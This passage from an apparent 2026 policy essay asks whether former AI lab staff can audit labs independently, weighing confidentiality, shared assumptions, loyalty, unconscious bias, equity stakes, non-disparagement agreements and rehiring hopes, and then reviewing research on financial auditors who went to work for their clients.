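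Rein's two projects are weak evidence that the general kind of knowledge carries over. He presumably knew more about where monitoring systems tend to fail when he started at OpenAI than when he started at Anthropic. But he still had a great deal to learn, since the second exercise also lasted three weeks, with two people this time, and needed about a dozen interviews.

Finding the "highly non-obvious" vulnerabilities at Anthropic required knowledge of Anthropic. A former OpenAI engineer would have had to learn Anthropic's infrastructure from scratch, just as Rein did. So a former employee adds most to an audit of the lab they left, which is also where their ties are closest. At a competing lab, those ties are less of a concern, but much of what they know is less useful, and they may wrongly assume that the second lab works like the first.

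### What a former employee may not use

Confidentiality further limits how much of this knowledge an auditor can use. Lab staff typically sign agreements that bind them after they leave, and trade-secret law protects a company's secrets even without one. A former employee generally can't disclose training methods, unpublished results, the design of security systems or plans for future models. But people can't unlearn the general skill and experience they gained in a job, and courts usually let them keep using it. Charnock and colleagues similarly divide the knowledge auditors might take from a lab into explicit knowledge, such as the details of how a company develops its models, and tacit knowledge, such as how its engineers approach a security problem.

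How much the duty of confidentiality limits a former employee depends on which lab they are auditing. At a former employer, they owe the duty to the lab being audited, which can waive it for the audit. They can then ask for a document that they know exists. Without a waiver, even describing that document to the rest of the audit team before the lab has shown it to them would be risky. At a competing lab, there is no easy way around the duty. The former employee can't tell the lab that a rival tried the same safeguard without success, even though this might be the most useful information in the audit. They can ask searching questions about the safeguard instead, but a lawyer might object to those too if they reveal what the rival did.

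Labs take confidentiality seriously. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. American trade-secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't extend that protection to disclosures made to a private auditor, or to disclosures about the many safety problems that break no law. Charnock and colleagues recommend that audit agreements preserve whistleblowing rights and bar the lab from suing evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. Such an agreement would protect the auditor from the lab under audit, but not from a previous employer that hadn't signed it.

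Auditors who learn about a lab through access it gives them face similar limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that labs show some information to only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive agreement. After the exercise at Anthropic, METR shared Rein's report with only some of its own staff, and only in redacted form. If Rein left METR, his replacement might need another three weeks at Anthropic.

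## How could a past job at a lab bias an auditor?

People who have worked at a lab know how it operates, but they also leave with habits of thought, friends and usually shares, each of which can bias an audit in a different way. DeAngelo's formula separates the chance of finding a problem from the chance of reporting it, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. For example, an auditor who sells all their shares in a lab will be no better at noticing a danger they learned to ignore while working there.

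### Shared assumptions

A lab decides which dangers to test for by writing threat models, which describe who or what could cause harm and how. It then builds tests and decides which results would call for stronger safeguards. Labs usually publish a version of all this as a safety framework. Someone who has worked with a framework for years may come to treat it as the definition of a safe lab, and bring that definition to their work as an auditor.

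Suppose a lab's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can give a beginner serious help in making a biological weapon. The lab tests its new model with 200 questions on laboratory methods, and the model scores below the cutoff, so the lab concludes that it doesn't need the stronger safeguards. An auditor who used to run tests like this one confirms that the questions weren't in the model's training data, that the lab tested a version without the usual refusals, and that the graders marked the answers consistently. She then reports that the lab's conclusion is sound.

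A microbiologist who had never worked at an AI lab might first ask why the test is about beginners, when a trained biologist with the model's help could do more damage, or whether written questions can measure the hands-on skill that such a project needs. A public health researcher might start with harm that emerges from how people use AI, such as addiction to it or help with self-harm, rather than with weapons. This is one of the four categories of risk that Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover. If the lab's framework omits that category, the former employee could check every line of the framework without coming across the subject.

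Assumptions that an auditor shares with her former lab make her less likely to find a problem, but they don't affect whether she reports the problems she finds. They can therefore affect a completely honest auditor who owns no shares in the lab and has no friends there. They are also hard to spot in the finished report, which may be excellent on everything it covers.

A past job at a lab is only part of the reason an auditor might favor the company's approach. Under the White House accord, auditors are to assess whether a company's controls work, so any auditor who follows it will start with the controls the company chose. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting auditors define their own metrics and criteria instead of simply validating the company's approach. That would help, but a team made up entirely of former lab staff might write criteria that closely resemble the framework they already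 know.

Working at a lab doesn't always blind auditors to flaws in a lab's threat model. METR's founder and several of its staff came from labs, but in May METR still criticized Anthropic's threat model for overlooking the danger of AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it.

### Loyalty to the old team

People often still say "we" about a company after they have left it. Researchers call this identification, which means drawing part of one's sense of self from feeling at one with an organisation. In *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, Bamber and Iyer (2007) analysed responses from 252 practising financial auditors. The auditors did identify with their clients, and those who identified more strongly were more likely to give way to the client's preferred position. Auditors who had more experience or identified more with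 their own profession gave way less.

The finding is a correlation, and it may partly arise because auditors who keep agreeing with a client come to feel closer to it. Svanberg and Öhman (2015), in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, got similar results from 141 auditors at smaller firms in Sweden. They also linked identification to a wider set of acts that reduce audit quality. In accounting research, such acts typically include accepting a weak explanation or cutting a test short. These would make an auditor less likely to find a problem, so loyalty can lower both of DeAngelo's probabilities.

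Not every attachment to a client does harm. In *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, Herda and Lavelle found that identifying with a client and being committed to it had opposite effects on auditors' objectivity. Something similar is plausible for former lab staff. One might push hard on a safety problem because they badly want their old lab to get it right, while another who still feels part of the team might take the same problem as personal criticism. Asking in an interview whether they care about the lab wouldn't distinguish them, because both would say yes.

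Bamber and Iyer's result suggests that professional identity can counter an auditor's attachment to a client, but AI auditors may not have this protection yet. Bauer points out in *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience* that, according to social identity theory, a strong professional identity helps only if it is salient, or roughly, at the front of the auditor's mind. Financial auditors have exams, licences and a code of ethics to put it there. A researcher who moves from a lab to an evaluator has none of these, and probably thinks of themselves as an AI safety researcher, as do many people on the lab's safety team. Their professional identity could therefore make them identify more closely with the lab.

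### Bias that the auditor doesn't notice

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that conflicts of interest usually bias people without their knowing it, and that the deliberate concealment most people worry about is the exception. Drawing on earlier psychology experiments, they say that people with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it, examine contrary evidence more harshly, and sincerely believe they have been fair. Even a superficial tie to one side can lead people to read ambiguous information in that side's favour. Moore and colleagues doubt that anything gives auditors and clients a common identity more effectively than moving staff between them.

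If they are right, an auditor's own assurances of fairness are weak evidence. They quote Gary Shamis, who told the US Securities and Exchange Commission on behalf of the accountants' professional body in 2000: "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." Shamis may well have believed this, and a former lab employee who promises to judge old colleagues fairly may be just as sincere but just as poorly placed to know whether they will.

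Their article is mostly theory, but three of its four authors later tested part of it. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five difficult cases that the rules did not clearly settle. They told half the auditors that the company in the case had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, against 21 percent for those assigned to the investor. Nobody paid them to favour either side, and they never met a client. They also had reason to guard against bias, because the consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed in a scandal over its audits.

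A second experiment tested whether people could avoid the bias when paid to be accurate. The researchers recruited 112 members of the public and assigned half of them to be agents for either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. Each agent gave the client a public opinion of the company's value, then gave the experimenters a private valuation. Agents earned extra money if their private valuation was close to one set by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. Even so, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their roles had affected them but underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their figure by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by about $0.1 million. Together, those effects would account for only $1 million of the nearly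 $8 million gap.

The researchers expected agents to be more biased when they stood to earn more from the client or had spent a few minutes getting to know the client, but neither made a significant difference to the private valuations. The experiments don't rule out an effect of money or friendship, since each had only 56 agents spread over six groups, and exchanging hometowns and hobbies creates a much weaker bond than working next to someone for four years. But the results suggest that having taken a side can be enough to bias an auditor.

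Former lab staff have spent much longer on one side than the agents in the experiment did. But the agents gave their private valuations just after acting for a client, and nobody was retested a year later, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the effect wears off once someone leaves.

The first experiment also tested whether auditors are less biased when they form their own view before judging the client's. Moore and colleagues had noted in 2006 that people are readier to endorse someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. An auditor who starts from the lab's argument that its model is safe is in that position, so writing down their own view first might help. In the 2010 experiment, some auditors had to work out the correct accounting before judging the company's version, and others did so afterwards. The order made no significant difference. The idea may still be worth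 trying in AI audits, because forming a view first might widen the search, but nobody should count on it to remove a bias towards the client.

### Judging one's own work

Engineers who helped build a lab's monitoring system know where its weak points are, so they are more likely than almost anyone else to find a problem there, unless they decided years ago that those weak points didn't matter.

Suppose the engineer once agreed to leave the monitor off during internal test runs, because it was expensive to run and the tests seemed harmless. Two years later the engineer is on the audit team and sees that the monitor is still off during tests, although the models are now far more capable. Reporting this as a serious flaw means admitting the original decision was a mistake, or at least explaining why it was reasonable then and isn't now. It is easier to remember the good reasons for the decision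 and move on.

Moore and colleagues describe how this can get worse over several years. An auditor lets a borderline practice pass in the first year. In the second, the client goes a little further, and the auditor lets that pass too, since objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are both covering up. This is a hypothesis about how respectable auditors end up approving terrible accounts, and it concerns people who audit the same client repeatedly. But a former employee can already be partway through this process at their first audit, because they made the earlier decisions themselves.

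In self-review, an engineer may not see their old decision as a problem, or may see the problem and understate it. A manager who approved the test runs has the same reason to defend them, as does a policy adviser who drafted the part of the safety framework that allowed them.

This bias should fade as the lab replaces the systems that the former employee worked on, but it may last longer if the lab still uses design choices or frameworks from that time. A former employee can also be biased against the lab. An engineer who argued unsuccessfully for keeping the monitor on has a strong motive to find that the lab chose badly, although that finding could be correct.

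### Shares, options and pledges

Labs pay many of their staff partly in equity. Employees earn it over several years and generally keep what has vested when they leave. An auditor who used to work at a lab may therefore own part of the company they are auditing, and could lose money if the audit goes badly for it.

Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined stock holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at a reported $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average, although early employees presumably have far more than recent ones. Someone who left in the past year or two could easily have most of their wealth in the company's stock.

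Until recently they could do little about it, because shareholders in a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges or permits a sale. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. Staff could sell 10 percent of their shares that day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). A lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after a listing, covers most of the rest.

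MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the schedule for share sales from the company's prospectus. Non-founder directors, officers, consultants, and current and former employees could sell up to a combined 315 million shares on the first day. Another 303 million shares come out of lock-up on each of 15 December and 5 January, then 353 million on each of 19 January and 2 February. More are released after each earnings report over the next year.

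The lock-up and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that people could still acquire through options and other awards. Holders will be able to sell only about 4 percent of these shares by 31 December, when the accord's signatories are supposed to have hired their auditors, and about 10 percent by early February. These figures cover all holders, so an individual's position may differ, but a former Anthropic employee who joined an audit of the company this winter would probably still own most of their stock, even if they wanted to sell it.

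Once a lab is listed, an auditor who holds its shares can eventually sell them, and outsiders can value the stake at the market price. But the auditor can also watch the price move. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, so a holding worth $10 million at the opening had lost about $2 million by then. An auditor who sees swings of that size can easily guess what a damning report might do to the price. Listing also makes it harder to sell during an audit, because American law forbids people to trade on important information that the public doesn't have, and an embedded auditor would have plenty of it. Someone who doesn't sell before the audit begins may be unable to sell lawfully until long after it ends.

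OpenAI shares held by former staff are still private, so the company has a good deal of control over when they can be sold. Sam Altman has pushed its listing back to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Former Google DeepMind staff can sell their shares most easily because Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been listed for years. They should still check what they own indirectly. Dina reports that Google owns about 14 percent of Anthropic, so a former DeepMind researcher who kept their Alphabet shares has a small stake in Anthropic as well.

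Options, which give their owner the right to buy shares at a fixed price, can create a stronger incentive than shares do. If the share price is $88.30, using an option to buy at $60 would bring a gain of $28.30. If an unfavorable audit lowered the share price by 10 percent, to $79.47, that gain would fall by 31 percent, to $19.47. An auditor who holds options can therefore lose about three times as much, in percentage terms, as one who holds shares.

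Some lab employees have pledged part of their equity to charity. An auditor who has done this may still want to protect the lab's share price. A binding pledge means that they won't spend that money on themselves, but they may care more about the charity than about personal wealth. If they think the donation could save many lives, they may see a fall in the share price as a moral loss as well as a financial one.

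In DeAngelo's terms, money probably harms audits mostly at the reporting stage. In the second experiment by Moore and colleagues, how agents were paid changed how often they endorsed the client's public figure, but had no significant effect on their private estimates of the company's worth. Shareholders also have some reason to want problems found, since a disaster at the lab would hurt the share price more than an awkward audit would. An auditor with shares therefore has a motive to look hard for problems and tell the lab privately, but not to tell the public.

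Living among people who believe in the lab may distort an auditor's judgement more than owning its stock does, and the 2010 experiments are at least consistent with that. But auditors can sell shares more easily than they can change their friends, so it makes sense to deal with the financial tie first. A rule against holding shares would still have to be enforced. Bazerman and Lowenstein, in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, recall that partners at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers regularly held investments in companies the firm audited. The profession's standards plainly forbade this, but few of the partners complied, even though they knew in advance that regulators would look closely at their investments.

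### Promises not to criticise

A non-disparagement agreement forbids someone to criticise a company but still allows praise. Unlike a duty of confidentiality, which protects particular information, it can cover opinions and facts that are already public.

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign such agreements, promising never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing vested equity. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, had refused to sign. He said the equity at stake was about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

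Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days the company told former employees it would not take back theirs, and released them from their non-disparagement terms unless those terms were mutual. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. It said it was removing them and would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

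Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, large AI developers can't use contracts to stop staff who work on the most serious risks from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities, or to people inside the company who can act on them. The law doesn't mention private auditors or published audit reports.

A lead auditor who had signed a non-disparagement agreement like OpenAI's old one could still find problems but might be unable to report them. They could publish a favourable report about the lab but not an unfavourable one, and readers would have no way of knowing, because the agreement itself was secret. The exception for mutual agreements is also a problem, because people who negotiate mutual terms are likely to be senior, and senior people make the most attractive lead auditors. A lab that wants a credible audit can release the auditor in writing before work starts.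 If it refuses, that is a good reason to choose someone else.

Even without a contract, a lab can show its staff that talking to outsiders is risky. Two days after the accord was signed, OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers it accused of mishandling sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to Koch et al. (2026) in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece supporting AI whistleblowers. Another, Mikita Balesni, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". OpenAI says the three acted outside its established procedures. They dispute this and say they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

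Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but anyone at OpenAI thinking of becoming an auditor has seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute about contact with people like auditors.

### The hope of going back

An auditor who left a lab on good terms can often return, and the lab may pay far better than an evaluation organization does. This can affect their work even without an offer, if they think they might want a job there in a few years and that the people they are now interviewing would decide whether to hire them.

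The prospect of a job at the lab mostly threatens how an auditor reports problems. The auditor might still look hard for them, since finding a clever vulnerability is a good way to impress a future employer. But the auditor would have more reason to be careful about how the finding appears in public, and might describe a management failure as a technical problem that the lab is already fixing. A small result from the 2010 study suggests another danger, that an auditor can be visibly critical without being independent. When agents knew that their client could reward them with further business, they usually suggested changes to the client's valuation, but two-thirds of those changes would have made it more extreme in the client's favour.

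Other auditors may want a lab job too, but a former employee has a better chance of getting one, because the lab already knows their work and they have friends there who could recommend them. Studies of several other kinds of examiners have found that the hope of a future job doesn't always make them more lenient.

### Grievance and rivalry

Almost all the ties discussed so far make an auditor too kind to the lab, but people also leave labs angry. Some resign in protest over the company's approach to safety, some lose an argument about research, and some are fired. Korbak, Balesni and the third researcher, Jasmine Wang, would be obvious candidates for an audit team because they know OpenAI's safety work from the inside, but they also have an unresolved dispute with the company over their dismissal. If one of them audited OpenAI and reported something serious, the company could point to that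 dispute, and readers would have to decide how much weight to give it.

An auditor with a grievance will probably find more of the real problems and report more of the ones they find. That makes for a better audit by DeAngelo's definition. But the definition counts only genuine breaches, and an auditor can also report problems that aren't there.

Suppose an audit finds 100 suspicious things at a lab, of which 20 are serious problems and 80 are harmless. An auditor who is friendly to the lab reports 60 percent of the serious ones and 5 percent of the harmless ones, which makes 12 real problems and 4 false alarms. An auditor with a grudge reports 90 percent of the serious ones and 30 percent of the harmless ones, which makes 18 real problems and 24 false alarms. The second report contains 50 percent more real problems, but most of its items are false alarms. Readers can't tell which ones, but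 the lab can, and it will naturally respond by publicising the worst mistakes.

The report with six extra problems is more useful if someone competent checks every finding before anyone acts on it. If that report goes straight to the public, or much of the evidence is secret, its false alarms could discredit its other findings.

Former staff of one lab who audit a rival are free of most of the ties described above, since they didn't build the rival's systems and needn't own its shares. They also bring different assumptions, so they may notice things that the rival's own staff no longer see. But they may judge the rival by their old lab's practices and mark it down for choices that are merely different. Past disagreements between labs may also bias them. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements over its direction, and a former Anthropic employee may have absorbed a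 low opinion of OpenAI's safety work before auditing any of it.

An auditor who still owns shares in their old lab can have a financial stake in an audit of its rival. A harsh report might raise the value of those shares by sending the rival's customers to the old lab, but it could also lower their value if investors took it as bad news about AI in general. The direction of the bias isn't obvious even to the auditor, and an outsider would struggle to correct for it. The auditor could truthfully declare "no financial interest in the company audited" without disclosing the shares.

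### Who leaves, and whom a lab would hire

Much of this concern is weaker for people who left a lab over safety, because they have already shown that they will accept a loss in order to speak. Kokotajlo, for example, was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth. Someone like that seems unlikely to soften a report to stay on good terms with old colleagues. An evaluator that hired only such people might have a higher reporting rate than one that hired no former lab staff.

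Resigning over safety is strong evidence that someone is willing to report problems, but people who do so have already concluded that the lab is dangerous. A team made up of them would start the audit with its opinion of the lab largely formed. Colleagues who saw the same evidence and thought the lab was doing reasonably well are more likely to have stayed. Those who left may be right, and having changed their minds about an employer is some evidence of independent thought. But an audit team that hires them for their willingness to report also gets their prior opinion of the lab.

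A public resignation can also make an auditor less likely to find problems. Much of a former employee's value lies in getting people to talk, but staff who feel attacked by a former colleague may answer questions briefly and volunteer nothing.

Most people who leave a lab do so for a better offer, because they are tired, or to start a company, rather than in protest. We can't infer from their departure whether they would report an unwelcome finding. A few famous resignations are a poor guide to how the average former employee would behave.

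Labs also influence which former employees audit them. Under the accord, each company hires its own external auditor and can presumably find out who is on the team before signing. It has an obvious reason to prefer a firm that employs its friendly former staff to one that employs its critics. Moore and colleagues make the same point about financial auditors, whose clients choose them and are more likely to replace them after a critical report. So even if the former employees who want to be auditors are unusually willing to report problems, the ones who end up auditing their old lab may not be.

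## What happened when financial auditors went to work for their clients?

Financial auditors often leave their firm to work for a company it audits. These moves are much easier to study than lab employees' moves to evaluators, because public companies have to publish their accounts and name their auditor and senior executives. Researchers can therefore compare companies that hired from their auditor with companies that hired from elsewhere.

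In 2000 the Independence Standards Board, which then wrote independence rules for American auditors, warned about auditors who hope for a job with a client and about auditors' reluctance to challenge a former colleague, known as the alumni effect. Geiger, North and O'Connell (2002), in *The Auditor to Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management*, also report a concern that auditors who join a client could use what they know about the audit firm's tests to get around them.

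Several scandals seemed to confirm the danger. Until Waste Management corrected its accounts, every finance chief and chief accounting officer it had employed came from its auditor, Arthur Andersen. At Global Crossing, the vice president for finance had been the Andersen partner in charge of the company's audit. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door* (Kotb, Halabi and Elbardan, 2018) describes a later case at Colonial Bank, which collapsed in 2009. PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) had approved the accounts of the bank's parent company for six years. During that time, a senior manager on the audit took a top financial oversight job at Colonial, and PwC kept the client.

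But such executives were also common at companies without a scandal. Daugherty and Dickins (2008), in *The Value of 'Cooling Off'*, cite an estimate that about a third of finance chiefs at the 1,000 largest American companies had some earlier experience with their company's current audit firm. If that is right, many scandals would involve a former auditor even if hiring one did no harm.

### Abnormal accruals

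Many of the studies use abnormal accruals to judge a company's accounts. Accruals are the difference between the profit a company reports and the cash it takes in. If a company delivers $10 million of machines in December and the customer pays in February, the sale counts towards this year's profit but the cash arrives next year. Executives have to estimate many accruals, such as how much customers will fail to pay, and an optimistic estimate raises profit immediately.

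All companies have accruals, and growing companies tend to have more. Researchers therefore estimate how large a company's accruals should be, and treat whatever is left over as abnormal. The usual method is a version of a model that the accounting researcher Jennifer Jones published in 1991. It fits an equation to companies in the same industry:

accruals = a + b × (change in revenue − change in money owed by customers) + c × (property, plant and equipment) + abnormal accruals

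Researchers divide every term by the company's total assets a year earlier so they can compare large companies with small ones. Suppose the equation predicts accruals of 4 percent of assets for a company with $500 million in assets, and the company reports 9 percent. Its abnormal accruals are 5 percent of assets, or $25 million of profit that ordinary business doesn't explain.

Signed abnormal accruals can be positive or negative, so a high average suggests that companies are inflating their profits. Unsigned abnormal accruals measure only size, so they also capture companies that hide profit in a good year to report more in a bad one.

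Neither kind proves manipulation. A company that buys a competitor or launches a very successful product can have large abnormal accruals for honest reasons, and its auditor may have checked and rightly accepted them all.

### Executives who came from the auditor

Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, found signs of harm. Using data from 1998 and 1999, they compared companies that had a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director with companies that did not. Companies with a former partner had larger abnormal accruals, both signed and unsigned, even after Menon and Williams controlled for other likely influences. The signed result is more worrying because it suggests that these companies were inflating their profits, not just that their accruals were erratic.

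Lennox (2005), in *Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms*, found that companies were significantly more likely to get a clean audit opinion if an executive had previously worked for their audit firm. A clean opinion means that the auditor has no serious objection to the accounts, while other opinions may warn that the accounts are wrong or that the company could soon fail. The data came from companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 1995 and 1998. In 71.3 percent of the affiliations between executives and audit firms, the auditor had gone to work for a client, and in the rest, the company had hired an executive's old firm as its auditor.

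Lennox's result fits the theory that auditors are lenient towards former colleagues. But a company may also deserve a clean opinion more often when a well-trained accountant runs its finances. Auditors with a choice of jobs probably also avoid companies that are about to fail. Researchers can control for a company's measured financial health, but a former auditor may know more about its prospects than the published figures show.

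Geiger, North and O'Connell came to opposite conclusions in two versions of the same project. In December 2002 the SEC was asking for comments on its rules under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which had restricted these hires that summer, and Marshall Geiger sent it a draft that supported the restriction. The draft covers 116 companies that hired a senior finance executive directly from their audit firm between 1989 and 1999. All of these executives had been managers or partners at the firm. The researchers compared the companies with 116 similar ones that hired from outside public accounting, and with 73 that hired from a different audit firm. Average unsigned abnormal accruals, as a percentage of total assets, were:

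| Where the executive came from | Year before hire | Year of hire | Year after hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own auditor | 11.2 | 11.0 | 9.1 |
| Outside public accounting | 10.4 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| A different audit firm | 10.9 | 7.6 | 7.7 |

Companies that hired from their own auditor differed significantly from the others in abnormal accruals only in the year of the hire. Geiger and colleagues took this as evidence that the hiring companies were managing their earnings. But those companies' abnormal accruals stayed at about 11 percent of assets when the former auditor arrived, while the other companies' fell. The average signed figure was slightly below zero, so there was no sign of inflated profits either.

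In the published version, *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management* (2005), Geiger, North and O'Connell reversed their conclusion, saying that their results generally did not support regulators' concerns. They compared companies that hired from their auditor with three other groups, including companies that kept their existing finance executives, and focused on changes in accruals. They found that accruals increased no more at the companies that hired from their auditor, either just before or just after the hire.

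The switch from comparing levels to comparing changes may explain much of the reversal, because the draft's figures for these companies barely differ between the year before the hire and the year of the hire. The published version deserves more weight because it has better comparison groups and went through peer review. But if the result depends on whether researchers compare levels or changes, it is weak evidence for either conclusion.

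Lennox, whose 2005 paper had pointed to harm, then joined Geiger and North on a much larger study, which concluded that the restriction may have been unnecessary (Geiger, Lennox and North, 2007). According to a summary by HKUST (2011), the Hong Kong university where Lennox had worked, the study covered 3,176 newly hired accounting and finance officers from January 1985 to July 2002. Only 193, or 6.1 percent, came directly from the company's own audit firm.

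Investors seemed to like these appointments. When a company hired from its auditor, its shares rose by an average of 1.2 percent more than expected, compared with 0.2 percent across all the companies in the sample. At smaller companies the rise was 2.2 percent. HKUST attributes this partly to the former auditor's knowledge of the company, and partly to investors being reassured that someone who has seen the books is willing to work there. But share prices reflect what investors expect to gain, and they could gain from an auditor who asks fewer questions, at least for a while, as well as from a capable finance chief.

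The researchers also found that signed abnormal accruals, a possible sign of earnings manipulation, were similar after the appointment whether or not the executive came from the auditor. The SEC later took enforcement action over seriously misleading accounts at 0.5 percent of the companies that had hired from their auditor, compared with 3.1 percent of the others.

Only one of the 193 companies that hired from their auditor (0.5 percent) was an enforcement case, whereas we would expect about six at the other companies' rate. HKUST's summary calls this strong evidence. If hiring from the auditor made no difference, a result of one or none would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time, so the gap is probably not just luck, but three more cases would have made it unremarkable. The figures are better evidence that hiring former auditors doesn't greatly increase fraud than that it prevents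 fraud.

### Former partners on the audit committee

Some former audit partners join a client's board instead of its management. They often sit on the audit committee, the group of directors that hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, so they may supervise their old firm.

*Affiliated Former Partners on the Audit Committee* (Christensen, Omer and colleagues, 2019) covers clients of the four largest audit firms from 2004 to 2012. Its sample has 22,840 yearly observations, from 4,906 companies according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Study Finds Audit Committees Not Compromised by Big Four Alumni* (2019). In about 6 percent of the observations, the audit committee included a former partner of the company's current audit firm.

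These companies had 21 percent lower odds of publishing accounts that they later had to correct. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this would reduce a 16 percent chance of misstatement, the sample average, to about 13 percent. The odds of reporting a serious weakness in financial controls late were 26 percent lower. Former partners of other audit firms made no significant difference to either outcome, which suggests that knowing the company's own audit firm helps more than general experience as a partner.

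The second result adds less than it seems to, because the two measures mostly cover the same cases. Christensen and colleagues counted a weakness as reported late when the auditor approved a company's controls in a year whose accounts later needed correcting.

The evidence is against the worry that former partners will steer money to their old firm. Companies with a former partner of their auditor on the committee paid 3 percent less for their audits. Christensen and colleagues report that Naiker, Sharma and Sharma found in 2013 that companies with such a committee member also paid the firm less for non-audit services, such as tax advice, which can be worth a lot to an audit firm.

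The former partners' companies also had 35 percent lower odds of dismissing the audit firm in the following year, which would cut a 3 percent chance of dismissal to about 2 percent. This could be favouritism, or the committee may have been satisfied with a good and slightly cheaper audit.

It also complicates the finding about misstatements. Companies correct their old accounts only if somebody finds a mistake. A new audit firm has no earlier approval to defend and may be more likely to find mistakes, so companies that keep the same auditor could have fewer corrections without having fewer mistakes. Christensen and colleagues controlled for how long the audit firm had been the auditor and whether it was new, but not for whether the company replaced it later.

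The results may also look more certain than they are. Each company appears in the data almost five times on average, and a mistake that affects three years of accounts counts three times. The researchers did not adjust their margins of error for this repetition because they thought their data didn't suit the usual correction. Their model also linked auditors with the most expertise in an industry to more misstatements, contrary to earlier research, and they suspect that this reflects the companies in their sample. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, funded the project.

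By contrast, a 2017 study from China by He, Pittman, Rui and Wu found that audits were worse when auditors had social ties to members of the client's audit committee. Christensen and colleagues note that these ties included having attended the same university or having been teacher and student. They also argue that American rules are stricter, and point out that only 6 percent of the companies in the Chinese sample used one of the four largest audit firms. He and colleagues found no evidence of worse audits among the companies that did.

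### Why the results conflict

Kotb and colleagues reviewed 47 works on auditors who join their clients and concluded that nothing about these moves could be generalised. That seems a little too pessimistic, because differences between the studies explain some of the disagreement in their findings.

A finance chief prepares the accounts, often has a bonus that depends on them, and benefits if the auditor doesn't ask hard questions. A member of the audit committee is there to make sure the auditor does ask them. A former partner's influence over the audit might therefore do harm if he becomes finance chief and good if he joins the committee. Menon and Williams counted officers and directors together, so their result may mix the two effects.

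But the difference between the jobs can't be the whole explanation. Christensen and colleagues also found that the odds of a misstatement were about 56 percent lower when the chief executive or finance chief was a former partner of the company's auditor, a bigger drop than the one for audit committees. Only 2 percent of the observations included such an executive, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is the opposite of what the theory about finance chiefs predicts.

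Researchers also disagree about who counts as a former auditor. Geiger and his co-authors studied people who went straight from the audit firm to the client, while Christensen and colleagues included anyone who had ever been a partner at the firm. A manager who led the company's audit team until last month knows everyone on it and what they plan to test, while a partner who retired eight years ago from an office in another city may never have met them. Daugherty and Dickins cite work by Dowdell and Krishnan suggesting that the link between former auditors and managed earnings depends on the person's rank at the audit firm and how long they waited before joining the client.

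Regulators worry most about people who personally audited the company that hired them, but researchers can rarely identify them in the data. Geiger and his co-authors could not confirm that the executives in their 2002 draft had worked on the client's audit, though they thought most of them had. Christensen and colleagues could not tell whether the former partners in their study had ever led the client's audit. The best count dates from 1978, when Eugene Imhoff surveyed 258 auditors who had recently left their firms. He found that 53 had joined a client, and 42 of those had worked on its audit.

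Companies that hire their auditors differ from other companies to begin with. In Christensen and colleagues' data, companies with any former partner on the audit committee were larger and more profitable. The researchers weighted the comparison companies so that the two groups had the same averages for size, debt, profitability and about twenty other traits. This can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as how seriously a board takes its accounts.

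Former auditors know more about a client's books than other applicants do. If they turn down jobs at companies with something to hide, the companies that hire them will have cleaner accounts than average even if the hire changes nothing. That could explain both the market's reaction and the low rate of enforcement. A company that plans to bend the rules might also recruit someone who knows how its auditor checks its books, which would make the same kind of hire look harmful.

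*Selection bias in audit firm tenure research* (Zhou, Weber and Wen, 2024) shows that a similar problem distorts studies of how long a company keeps its audit firm. Those studies usually compare long relationships with short ones, but the companies and auditors that stay together differ from those that part. Following the same company over time avoids some of this problem, which is another reason to prefer the 2005 paper by Geiger and colleagues to their draft.

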